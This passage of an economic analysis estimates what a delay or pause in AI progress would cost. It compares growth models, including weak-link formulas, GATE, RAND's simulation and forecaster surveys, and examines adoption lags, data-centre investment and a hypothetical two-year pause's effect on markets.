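Forty years is an arbitrary place to stop counting. The usual alternative is to count all future years and discount them. If the delay leaves a permanent gap, the yearly loss grows as fast as the economy, at g1, while discounting shrinks it at rate r. The sum of all future losses, in today's dollars, is approximately

present value = L ÷ (r − g1)

where L is the yearly loss at the start. For a one-year delay to 4 percent growth, L is about $0.6 trillion. A discount rate of 7 percent gives a total of $20 trillion, 5 percent gives $61 trillion, and 4.1 percent gives more than $600 trillion. At 4 percent, each future year adds as much to the sum as the one before, so the sum never stops growing. Below 4 percent, each year adds more than the last. The present value of the loss is then infinite.

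The calculated cost of a delay can be infinite even at ordinary discount rates. Jones and Summers report that governments use rates from 3.5 percent in the United Kingdom to 7 percent in the United States. With 4 percent growth, the cost of a one-year delay is infinite at the British rate and $20 trillion at the American rate. With 10 percent growth, it is infinite at both rates. If growth keeps accelerating, it eventually exceeds any fixed discount rate.

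A published estimate can be finite even when the sums behind it are infinite. Jones and Summers divide the benefits of a year of innovation by its cost. Both have r − g, the discount rate minus the growth rate, in the denominator, so it cancels. They report that a dollar of research and development returns $66.70 at a discount rate of 1 percent. But growth in their example is 1.8 percent, so at that discount rate the benefits and the costs are both infinite sums.

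An infinite cost is useless for choosing a policy, because a delay of one day would cost as much as a delay of a century. A catastrophe that ended the economy would also cost an infinite amount, so any reduction in its probability would be worth an infinite amount. Subtracting one infinity from the other gives no answer, so output alone cannot settle whether to slow down.

Not every delay causes an infinite loss. The cost of postponing a one-off gain is finite at any discount rate, because the losses stop when the gain arrives. The same is true if output catches up within ten years to where it would have been without the delay. If the gap as a share of output shrinks by only 3 percent a year and the economy grows at 4 percent, the total loss is finite at any discount rate above 1 percent.

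Economists have several ways to get a finite total when a delay causes a lasting gap in output. One is to stop counting at some date, as Coefficient Giving does after 300 years. If the calculation only adds up discounted dollars, the total then depends on the cut-off. With 4 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, a one-year delay costs about $105 trillion over 100 years and $1,170 trillion over 300.

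Another option is to count wellbeing instead of dollars, on the grounds that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. A third is to allow for the chance that present trends will break down. Clancy's 2023 report combines the two. He assumes a fixed probability each year that the past stops being a useful guide to the future, and he counts the effects of a science pause only until that happens. In practice, this works like a discount rate.

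That approach suits ordinary science better than AI. Clancy counts explosive growth from AI among the ways the trends could break down, and he assumes that a pause doesn't affect what happens after they do. An estimate of the cost of postponing explosive growth has to include that effect.

The result can also reverse if humanity's future is finite. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers moving all progress forward by a year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because the sun makes Earth uninhabitable, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final, presumably much higher, level. If progress itself brings about the end, for instance through a deadly invention, the end also comes a year earlier, so people skip a year at today's level and gain nothing.

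If the end date is fixed, a year's delay costs the difference between the last year's output and this year's. If the end date moves back too, the delay costs nothing and adds a year of output at today's level, worth $31 trillion in the American example. In a model with no end date, the question of whether it moves doesn't arise. Forethought takes no position on which kind of ending is more likely, and its argument is about shifting all progress at once. If only AI slowed, medicine, energy and government could still advance, which could bring the end closer or push it further away.

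## How much growth would faster AI progress add?

The cost of a delay depends on how much growth AI would otherwise have added, and published estimates of that growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Most of the gap comes from differences between two kinds of model. Task-based models treat the economy as a list of tasks and estimate how many AI makes cheaper, and by how much. In acceleration models, AI also produces new ideas and more AI, so part of each year's gain goes toward increasing the next year's.

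### Counting the tasks

Suppose firms spend 2 percent of the economy's output on bookkeeping and AI halves the cost. Bookkeeping then uses up only 1 percent of output, and the workers and machines it no longer needs can produce something else. Total output rises by about 1 percent. The general rule is

gain in output = share of tasks affected × cost saving

with each task weighted by how much people spend on it.

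Acemoglu's 2024 projection of about 0.7 percent over ten years is the best-known use of this rule. He assumed that AI would affect just under 5 percent of tasks in that time and cut their cost by about 15 percent. The cost saving came from experiments with early language models, so the estimate is now mostly of historical interest. The rule itself is compatible with much larger gains. The economists Aghion and Bunel disputed Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

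### Weak links

Multiplying a share by a cost saving works badly once AI makes a task almost free, because of weak links, the tasks that AI cannot do well. A car journey shows why. If a third of the travel time is on the motorway, an infinitely fast motorway would cut the journey by a third and raise the average speed by half. No further improvement to the motorway would help. In the same way, making a share s of output free multiplies total output by

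1 ÷ (1 − s)

The journey is a special case, because how much people gain also depends on how easily they can replace one task with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which people shift toward a task when its relative price falls by 1 percent. If σ is below 1, tasks complement each other, and people spend a smaller share of their money on a task as it gets cheaper. Jones and Tonetti's general formula is

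output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same result as the journey. Below 0.5 the gain is smaller, and above 0.5 it is larger, so 1 ÷ (1 − s) is an upper limit only if σ is 0.5 or less. If σ reaches 1, making even one task free would make output infinite. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of output that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
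|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

In a 2026 article, Charles Jones uses this kind of calculation to argue that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a while. Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of the managing editor of the journal that published the article, reports his illustration that replacing all cognitive labour would raise output by 19 percent. The blog describes cognitive labour as 50 percent of economic inputs, but the 19 percent figure fits a share of one third. Workers receive about two thirds of US output, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. At σ = 0.3, making that third of output free would raise output by 19 percent (their draft rounds it to 18), while making half of all output free would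 raise it by 35 percent.

The 19 percent figure also assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 percent. That larger gain would depend on successful retraining and take years to achieve.

The value of σ matters even more. Free cognitive work would raise output by 238 percent if σ were 0.75, more than twelve times as much as at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. The history of computing is evidence for a low value. Desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but, as Jones points out, people are not 100 million times more productive. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, adds that the share of US output paid to computers has fallen from about 3 percent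 to 2 percent over the past 25 years. Computers became cheaper faster than people found uses for them, which is what happens when tasks complement each other. But AI might be able to take over the surrounding tasks, which computers could not, and then the past would be a poor guide.

### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that Anthropic's research institute published in September, estimates when the gains from automating tasks would arrive. It models AI that does cognitive work but no physical work, with σ = 0.5, and compares the resulting economy with one without AI.

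*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Axios, 2026) describes three scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 and output is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of tasks and output is 8.3 percent higher. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output is 32 percent higher, the economy is growing by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

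Hardly any of this growth comes from AI doing research. Faster innovation raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent in all three scenarios, because new ideas accumulate slowly and research still needs people to do physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues think this estimate is probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Their extreme scenario shows that an economy can grow by 15 percent a year for a while without a lasting rise in its growth rate, if a large one-time gain in output arrives within a few years. The model does not cover what happens after 2030.

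The authors do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. Feeding the median answers into the model produced a result close to the substantial scenario. Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so today's growth figures are compatible with any of them. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising.

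### When automation produces more automation

Jones and Tonetti's projections go further, because automation in their model speeds up research, which produces better machines, which in turn take over more tasks. The projections start from their account of past growth, in which replacing a worker saves nothing when a machine first becomes as cheap as the worker, but gains follow because the machine keeps improving and the worker barely does. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but their existing machines had continued to improve, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

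The evidence for this history is weak. There are no official records of which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool, which they call their "heroic measurement".

They then project growth under two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy start to improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The economy as a whole is not on this path yet, since 4.2 percent is about twice actual US growth.

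The two projections differ so much because of a single number, Φ, the percentage by which output eventually rises if research spending rises by 1 percent. The rise includes the effects of better ideas, more automation and more capital. Research spending is a fixed share of output in the model, so any rise in output pays for more research. As with AI that improves AI, growth explodes above a threshold, here a Φ of 1. Below it, growth settles at

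g = Φn ÷ (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti get 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business. With population growth of 1 percent, a Φ of 0.95 implies that growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year. With a Φ of 0.90 it would settle at 9 percent. The economy approaches these rates so slowly that they have little effect on output in this century.

In the private business projection, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always keep 3 percent of tasks. The two growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years but end up completely different. Whether AI will one day be able to do every job therefore makes little difference to what a delay would cost in the meantime, at least if automation continues at its historical pace.

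Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary. An earlier draft put income in 2060 at 19 percent above trend instead of 13. (This figure is unrelated to the 19 percent for cognitive work.) Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each camp takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case as of July.

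### What double-digit growth would require

Several people in the AI industry expect more growth, and sooner. Amodei has suggested about 10 to 15 percent a year, and the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the coming decade could bring 30 percent or more, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for the economy to double in the 2030s, perhaps more than once. The economists Moll and Imas examined these forecasts in September 2026 and argued for a forecast of 4 to 5 percent rather than 10.

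The weak-links formula shows roughly what each forecast requires. Suppose growth would be 2 percent a year without AI. If AI raised it to 4.5 percent for ten years, output would end up 27 percent above the path without AI. To achieve that, AI would have to make 22 percent of output free at σ = 0.5, or 43 percent at σ = 0.3. Automating cognitive work alone could be enough, or nearly enough if workers move to other jobs.

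Growth of 10 percent for a decade would more than double output relative to the path without AI. To do that, AI would have to make 53 percent of output free at σ = 0.5, and 83 percent at σ = 0.3. That is far more than all cognitive work, so robots would have to take over much of the physical work within the same ten years. For 30 percent growth, the shares are 91 percent and 99.7 percent. All these shares would be lower if displaced workers found other jobs or if investment in machines rose, and both happen in the acceleration models.

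### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built the best-known acceleration model, which it calls GATE. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes a loop with three parts:

- Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", the amount of computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of human tasks, and lets it supply more digital workers for each task.
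- The extra labour raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research.

In the model, a planner who can foresee the results chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of total consumption over time. The model also includes weak links, with a default setting equivalent to a σ of about 0.6, and building data centres or factories too quickly is expensive.

With these settings, growth in world output reaches 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of them. Much of the difference between these results and the 19 percent total gain from free cognitive work comes from the default assumption that all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. At GATE's default σ, automating 30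 percent of tasks and moving everyone who did them to the other 70 percent raises the economy's effective labour to about 2.5 times its old level. If that happens within a few years, growth during those years is very high.

Potlogea and Ho call the model's early growth "far too aggressive to be plausible" and consider 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The clearest reason is the investment it would require. In the model, the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, because full automation could replace human labour that costs about $50 trillion a year. Actual spending was far less, and even the $1 trillion or more that analysts expect four large American technology companies to spend in 2027 would be about a twenty-fifth of the $25 trillion.

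The model also leaves out several things that would slow growth, including the time firms need to adopt new technology, the robots needed for manual work, and the power of large companies to restrict output. Potlogea and Ho therefore added three obstacles. In the revised version, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50 percent chance that AI never automates more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never find other work. With all three obstacles, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and explosive around full automation.

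They admit that they don't know exactly why investment in the model is so far from actual investment. Companies might be investing too little, or investors might see something that the model misses. Because growth in the model depends on investment that did not happen, the gap is a reason to distrust its dates, but less of a reason to dismiss its mechanism. Critics in the AI industry think GATE is too cautious because it rules out AI systems that rapidly improve their own software without many more chips. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is unreasonable to be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

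### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND simulation, comes closer to a policy choice by comparing two economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people, mainly by making researchers 10 to 90 percent more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job themselves and firms can copy them at will. Because many of the inputs are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

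Growth averaged 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. Over twenty years, those rates multiply output by 1.5 and 3.1, so Agent World's economy should be about 2.1 times as large as Tool World's in 2045. Sytsma instead describes it as "nearly four times larger" in one place, three times in another and 3.6 times in a third.

Both figures can be right because they average different things. Sytsma calculated the size of the economy in each run and averaged the sizes, which gives much more weight to runs with very fast growth. Suppose half the runs grow at 2 percent a year and half at 9.6 percent. Average growth is 5.8 percent, but the slow economies end up the same size as Tool World's and the fast ones 4.2 times as large, so the average size is 2.6 times Tool World's. In some of Sytsma's runs, output in 2045 is several orders of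 magnitude larger than in Tool World. In a set of 1,000 runs, a single economy 1,000 times the size of Tool World's would add 1 to that average multiple.

A few extreme runs dominate the "nearly four times" figure, so the median gives a better idea of a typical run. Growth in the median run of Agent World is 4.6 percent, which makes its economy about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. That is still a big difference.

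Most of the variation comes from how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support and how much of its output society spends on that computing power. Sytsma varies the number of AI workers per unit of computing power a thousandfold and calls the range highly speculative. The model treats AI and human workers as perfect substitutes, so there are no weak links between them, and it assumes developers have solved the safety problems. Sytsma presents the model as an upper bound. The largest gains arrive only when AI makes up at least 90 percent of the research workforce. Below 25 percent, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World.

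Sytsma also calculated the value of AI agents becoming able to multiply themselves one year sooner. With output counted only until 2045 and discounted by 8 percent a year, the median value is 0.6 times a year's output, or about 5 percent of a year's output for each month sooner. In one run in twenty, the value is at least 3.8 times a year's output.

Sytsma's figure of 0.6 is too high as an estimate of the cost of slowing AI, because the method moves the whole economy forward by a year, including the growth it would have had without AI agents. An economy growing at a steady 2 percent would get about 0.2 by the same method. Subtracting that leaves a cost of roughly 0.4 times a year's output for a one-year delay, or about $12 trillion for the United States.

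The correction changes one of Sytsma's conclusions. To make up for the lost output, Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's output, depending on how strongly society dislikes risk. Sytsma divides the lowest figure by the monthly value of speed and concludes that safety measures are not worth a delay of more than about 24 months. Removing ordinary growth raises this limit to about 36 months. Both limits depend heavily on the time horizon. If the growth difference continues after 2045, the required benefits rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times a year's output.

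### What forecasters expect

The models disagree so widely that expert opinion is a useful check. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 2.0 percent that government and private forecasters typically assume for the medium run.

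The economists made these forecasts even though, on average, they saw a 61 percent chance of "moderate or rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI systems work independently on tasks that take skilled people days, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). When the researchers asked about their rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts still expected growth of only about 4 percent.

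Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore settle only a small part of the argument about what a slowdown costs. The survey ended in February 2026, and some respondents may since have changed their minds about how likely rapid progress is. That should matter less for the 4 percent forecast, which already assumes rapid progress. This forecast is close to the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas defend and to the 4.6 percent in RAND's median run, although RAND's model reaches its figure for different reasons because it leaves out weak links.

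### What each estimate implies for a one-year delay

The next table converts these estimates into losses from delay, again assuming US output of $31 trillion and 2 percent growth without AI, with no discounting. It treats the gains from task-based models as level effects. For the other estimates, it shows the percentage of output lost each year after the delay ends, for as long as growth stays at the higher rate.

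| Estimate | What AI adds | Loss from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7 percent of output | $0.2 trillion in total |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 1.6 percent | $0.5 trillion in total |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 8.3 percent | $2.6 trillion in total |
| Jones and Tonetti, free cognitive work | 19 percent | $5.9 trillion in total |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 32 percent | $9.9 trillion in total |
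| Karger and colleagues, rapid AI progress | Growth of 4 percent | 2.0 percent of output a year |
| Sytsma, median run | Growth of 4.6 percent | 2.6 percent a year |
| Potlogea and Ho, with all three obstacles | Growth of 12 percent | 9.5 percent a year |
| *GATE*, default | Growth of 23 percent | 19 percent a year |

The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues could belong in either half of the table. A one-year delay would cost $9.9 trillion once if growth fell back to 2 percent after 2030, but it would lower output by 12 percent at every later date if growth stayed at 15 percent. Nothing before 2030 in their model shows which would happen.

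The table also assumes that a delay postpones all of AI's gains. Existing AI would keep spreading during a pause, so this overstates the loss, most of all for the modest estimates, where much of the gain comes from adopting today's systems. The largest losses come from AI systems that nobody has built yet, and a pause would postpone almost all of the gains from those. In both RAND's model and GATE, these systems can do most human work and help produce their own successors, which is the kind of AI that advocates of pacing most want to approach slowly.

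## What does the economy gain and lose while AI is slowed?

Existing models would stay in use during a pause, and most firms have barely begun to get value from them. The economic cost of a pause therefore depends on how much more value firms could get from these models without better ones.

### How far AI has spread

The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. In the latest results, 25.0 percent of workplaces used it and 28.2 percent expected to be using it within six months (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share using it was between 17 and 20 percent (Census Bureau 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the bureau broadened the question that month.

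Last winter, 57 percent of the firms using AI had brought it into three or fewer parts of the business, most often sales and marketing. This figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper that draws on extra questions the bureau asked at the time. Overall, 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment, since large firms adopt more.

As a rough calculation, suppose that present models will eventually reach firms with 80 percent of all workers, up from 32 percent now, and that today's users apply them to half of the work they eventually will. Firms would so far have realised a fifth of the possible gain (32/80 × 1/2), and the other four fifths would still arrive during a pause. The 80 percent and the half are guesses, but the remaining share stays large for most plausible values.

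Firms lag because they need more than a capable model. A bank that wants AI to process loan applications has to connect it to customer records, redesign the steps around it, train staff to check its work and satisfy its regulator that someone is accountable for mistakes. Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) treat these changes as a fixed adjustment cost, often high and not directly observable, in their research note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They add that a 10 percent improvement on one task does not necessarily make the whole firm 10 percent more productive.

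Software is the clearest case, because developers leave a public record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180 percent more changes to their code and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that users can install. People still had to review the code and decide what to ship. The researchers estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for weak links in the economy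 as a whole.

Even the extra releases may be worth less than they seem. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the study covers, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, so they may miss some of the gains.

Surveys of managers show the same gap between gains on tasks and business results. The consulting firm McKinsey ran an online survey in May and June 2026 that drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent of organisations reported any contribution to operating profit, according to ITPro. People who answer a consultancy's survey about AI are probably keener on it than average, so the true share may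 be lower. Profit is also an imperfect measure of the benefit, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition passes much of the saving on to customers.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. They presumably assumed that models would improve, so they may expect a smaller gain from current ones.

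### What only better models can do

An opinion article in The National concludes from such evidence that firms would lose little if the frontier slowed, because they have "an enormous backlog of economically valuable opportunities". But some tasks are beyond a given model, however many firms adopt it and however much they practise with it. The data published with *The AI Buildout and the Economy* include the length of the longest software task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. It was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and an hour for the best model of February 2025.

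The GitHub study supports this reply too. Releases rose by 10 percent with autocomplete, by 20 percent with agents that work alongside the developer, and by 30 percent for people who used all the tools. If progress had stopped at autocomplete, full adoption would have raised releases by only about 10 percent. Demirer and colleagues also found that the effects followed the timing of major model launches, so users benefit quickly from better models, at least in coding.

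Whether a backlog keeps the losses from delay small depends on how firms adopt successive models. Suppose a company needs five years to reorganise itself around AI and a better model appears in the third year. If the company can plug the new model into its existing systems, it benefits almost at once, so a year's delay means losing a year of that benefit. If the unfinished reorganisation is holding the company back, the better model would have gone unused, so the company loses very little from the delay. Programmers seem closer to the first case when they write code and to the second when they ship it. Slower AI progress might even speed up adoption, since a manager who expects a far better model in six months has a reason to put off building around the current one. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

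In his model of a pause, Peter McCluskey, the investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, assumes that half of AI's near-term economic value requires new frontier training, and he tests 25 and 80 percent as alternatives. These shares are judgements, and the estimated cost of a pause depends heavily on them. Postponing a 10 percent gain in US output by one year would cost $3.1 trillion if the whole gain required better models. The cost would be about $0.8 trillion if a quarter of the gain required them, $1.6 trillion if half did, and $2.5 trillion if 80 percent did.

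### How much growth comes from building data centres

A slowdown could also reduce output immediately by cutting companies' spending on data centres and chips. Estimates of how much that spending contributes to growth differ widely. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment to growth for the whole of 2025 at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo.

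Much of the conflict arises because the estimates count different things. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for imports, so US GDP does not change. An estimate that counts the investment but ignores the imports is too high.

Soto and colleagues estimated that AI-related spending added 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported. That is 35 percent of growth, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Without the subtraction, the share would be about 56 percent. This is close to Bloomberg's estimate of about half of growth over the past year, and to the 50.2 percent that the bank ING found for the year to the second quarter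 without subtracting imports, as Knightley reported.

AI investment's contribution to growth, net of imports, varies from quarter to quarter. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment and imports roughly cancelled out in the third quarter of 2026. For 2025, the consultancy Capital Economics estimated a contribution of 0.3 percentage points and the International Monetary Fund 0.5, according to Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy*. At the high end, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimated 1.3 points, as reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). These contributions sound more dramatic when quoted as shares of growth, since one percentage point is half of growth when the economy grows by 2 percent and all of it when the economy grows by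 1 percent.

None of these estimates measures what would have happened without the boom. AI companies compete with everyone else for loans, electricity and builders, and other investment has suffered. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 percent over the past year, and that factory construction fell by 22 percent. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, says that the US would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers", which would be true if nothing had taken their place.

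In that article Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what GDP would have been without the boom. He took the spending on data centres and their equipment above its 2015–2022 trend, which had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that 75 percent of it went on imports. In the simulation the central bank responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which holds back housing and other borrowing. He estimated that the construction boom alone had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent since mid-2024, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend.

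This is the relevant estimate for judging a slowdown because it accounts for how the rest of the economy would respond. As Furman stresses, it comes from one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

### What a fall in spending would do

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies kept spending $840 billion a year on data centres and equipment, Furman's figure for the current rate, the spending would stop adding to growth but output would not fall. A drop in spending would reduce output. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports a Capital Economics estimate that a 10 percent yearly drop in AI spending from current levels would take about 0.1 percent off GDP growth.

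That fits Furman's figures. The buildout is about 2.5 percent of GDP, so a 10 percent drop in it is 0.25 percent of GDP. Americans produce a quarter of what that money buys, so the direct loss is about 0.06 percent. Lost wages and orders elsewhere could plausibly bring the total to 0.1 percent. By the same reasoning, even a complete stop would take only 0.6 to 1 percent off GDP. The loss would fall hard on particular people, though. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman estimate that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend.

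Share prices are the larger risk. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that spending by people who own AI shares is adding about 0.5 percentage points to growth this year, and that a 20 percent fall in the S&P 500 would instead subtract 0.5 points. He called the combined loss of 1 point "a sharp slowdown" rather than a recession. Furman's simulation shows a milder effect, with growth about half a point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second if the construction boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared.

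### McCluskey's two-year pause

McCluskey worked out what a strict pause would do to markets, partly to protect his own investments. In his scenario, governments become alarmed in late 2027, and from the start of 2028 an international agency restricts any data centre more powerful than roughly the level needed for the best AI of 2026. AI capabilities then improve at a fifth of their normal speed. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, but the idle chips become cheaper to rent, so some customers use more AI.

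Interest rates matter almost as much as training in this model. McCluskey expects rates in 2029 of roughly 7 percent with a pause and 11 percent without any regulation, because an unrestricted AI industry would borrow heavily and grow fast. A dollar of profit ten years away is worth 51 cents today at 7 percent and 35 cents at 11 percent. The pause lowers the profits that investors expect from AI but raises the present value of other companies' profits. The table shows his predicted change in share values.

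| Sector | Immediately | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI labs | −69 percent | −64 percent |
| Chip makers | −56 percent | −50 percent |
| AI applications | −44 percent | −34 percent |
| Large cloud companies | −34 percent | −24 percent |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | −12 percent | −1 percent |
| Whole S&P 500 | −28 percent | −18 percent |

Most of the losses outside AI come from panic, which McCluskey attributes to investors' risk aversion and to forced sales by people who had borrowed to buy shares. These losses almost disappear within a year.

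Combining his figures with those of Capital Economics gives a rough estimate of the lost output. If training takes half of all AI spending (an illustrative share), cutting it by 90 percent lowers total AI spending by 45 percent, which reduces GDP by about 0.45 percent. A 28 percent fall in share prices, scaled up from Brown's figures, reduces GDP by about 1.4 percent. Together they would lower growth by roughly 1.8 points in the first year, leaving an economy that had been growing at 2 percent with almost no growth. Furman's half a point is the low end of the range. The first-year loss is between $150 billion and nearly $600 billion.

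The interest rates are the weakest part of McCluskey's analysis. The gap between 7 and 11 percent exists because he assumes that unregulated growth would reach 30 percent a year by 2040 and that investors will expect this in 2028. If investors expected ordinary growth, a pause would barely move interest rates, and the rest of the market would get less relief, but the AI sector would also have less to lose.

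### Would the boom restart?

A few hundred billion dollars is small compared with the trillions that a long delay could cost. The more serious objection to a pause is that its effects might last longer than anyone intended. A pause lowers expected profits, so lenders and shareholders withdraw. Companies cancel orders for chips and power, and suppliers close production lines and lay off specialists. When the pause ends, the industry has to rebuild all this with money from investors who now know that governments can stop it again. A two-year pause could therefore set AI back by five years or more.

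The industry's finances make this more plausible than it was two years ago. Large technology companies used to pay for data centres out of profits. Since late 2025 their capital spending has exceeded the cash their operations bring in, and they have raised over $100 billion of new debt, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog. NDTV reported that four of them also have almost $2.4 trillion in commitments for leases, energy and the like. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five biggest spenders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. Furman's simulation cannot capture such a wave of defaults because its model treats a bust as roughly the boom in reverse.

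There are also reasons to expect a recovery. Finished data centres would still be there, and customers would still pay to use existing models. Railways and the internet both went through severe crashes and later delivered what their promoters had promised. The comparison is imperfect because railway track and optical fibre last for decades, while AI chips go out of date within a few years. In McCluskey's model, AI revenue falls by 2 percent in the first year of the pause and grows by 33 percent in the second, but he assumes that training resumes in 2030 under moderate rules, so this result is not evidence that the industry would recover.

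The fall in share prices he predicts depends more on the rules after the pause than on its length, which suggests that investors would care most about what they expect afterwards. A pause with a fixed end and published conditions for resuming should therefore do less lasting damage than an open-ended one, and a wait of 60 to 90 days between models should do even less. A policy that lets companies keep selling today's AI also leaves them with income to make their debt payments.

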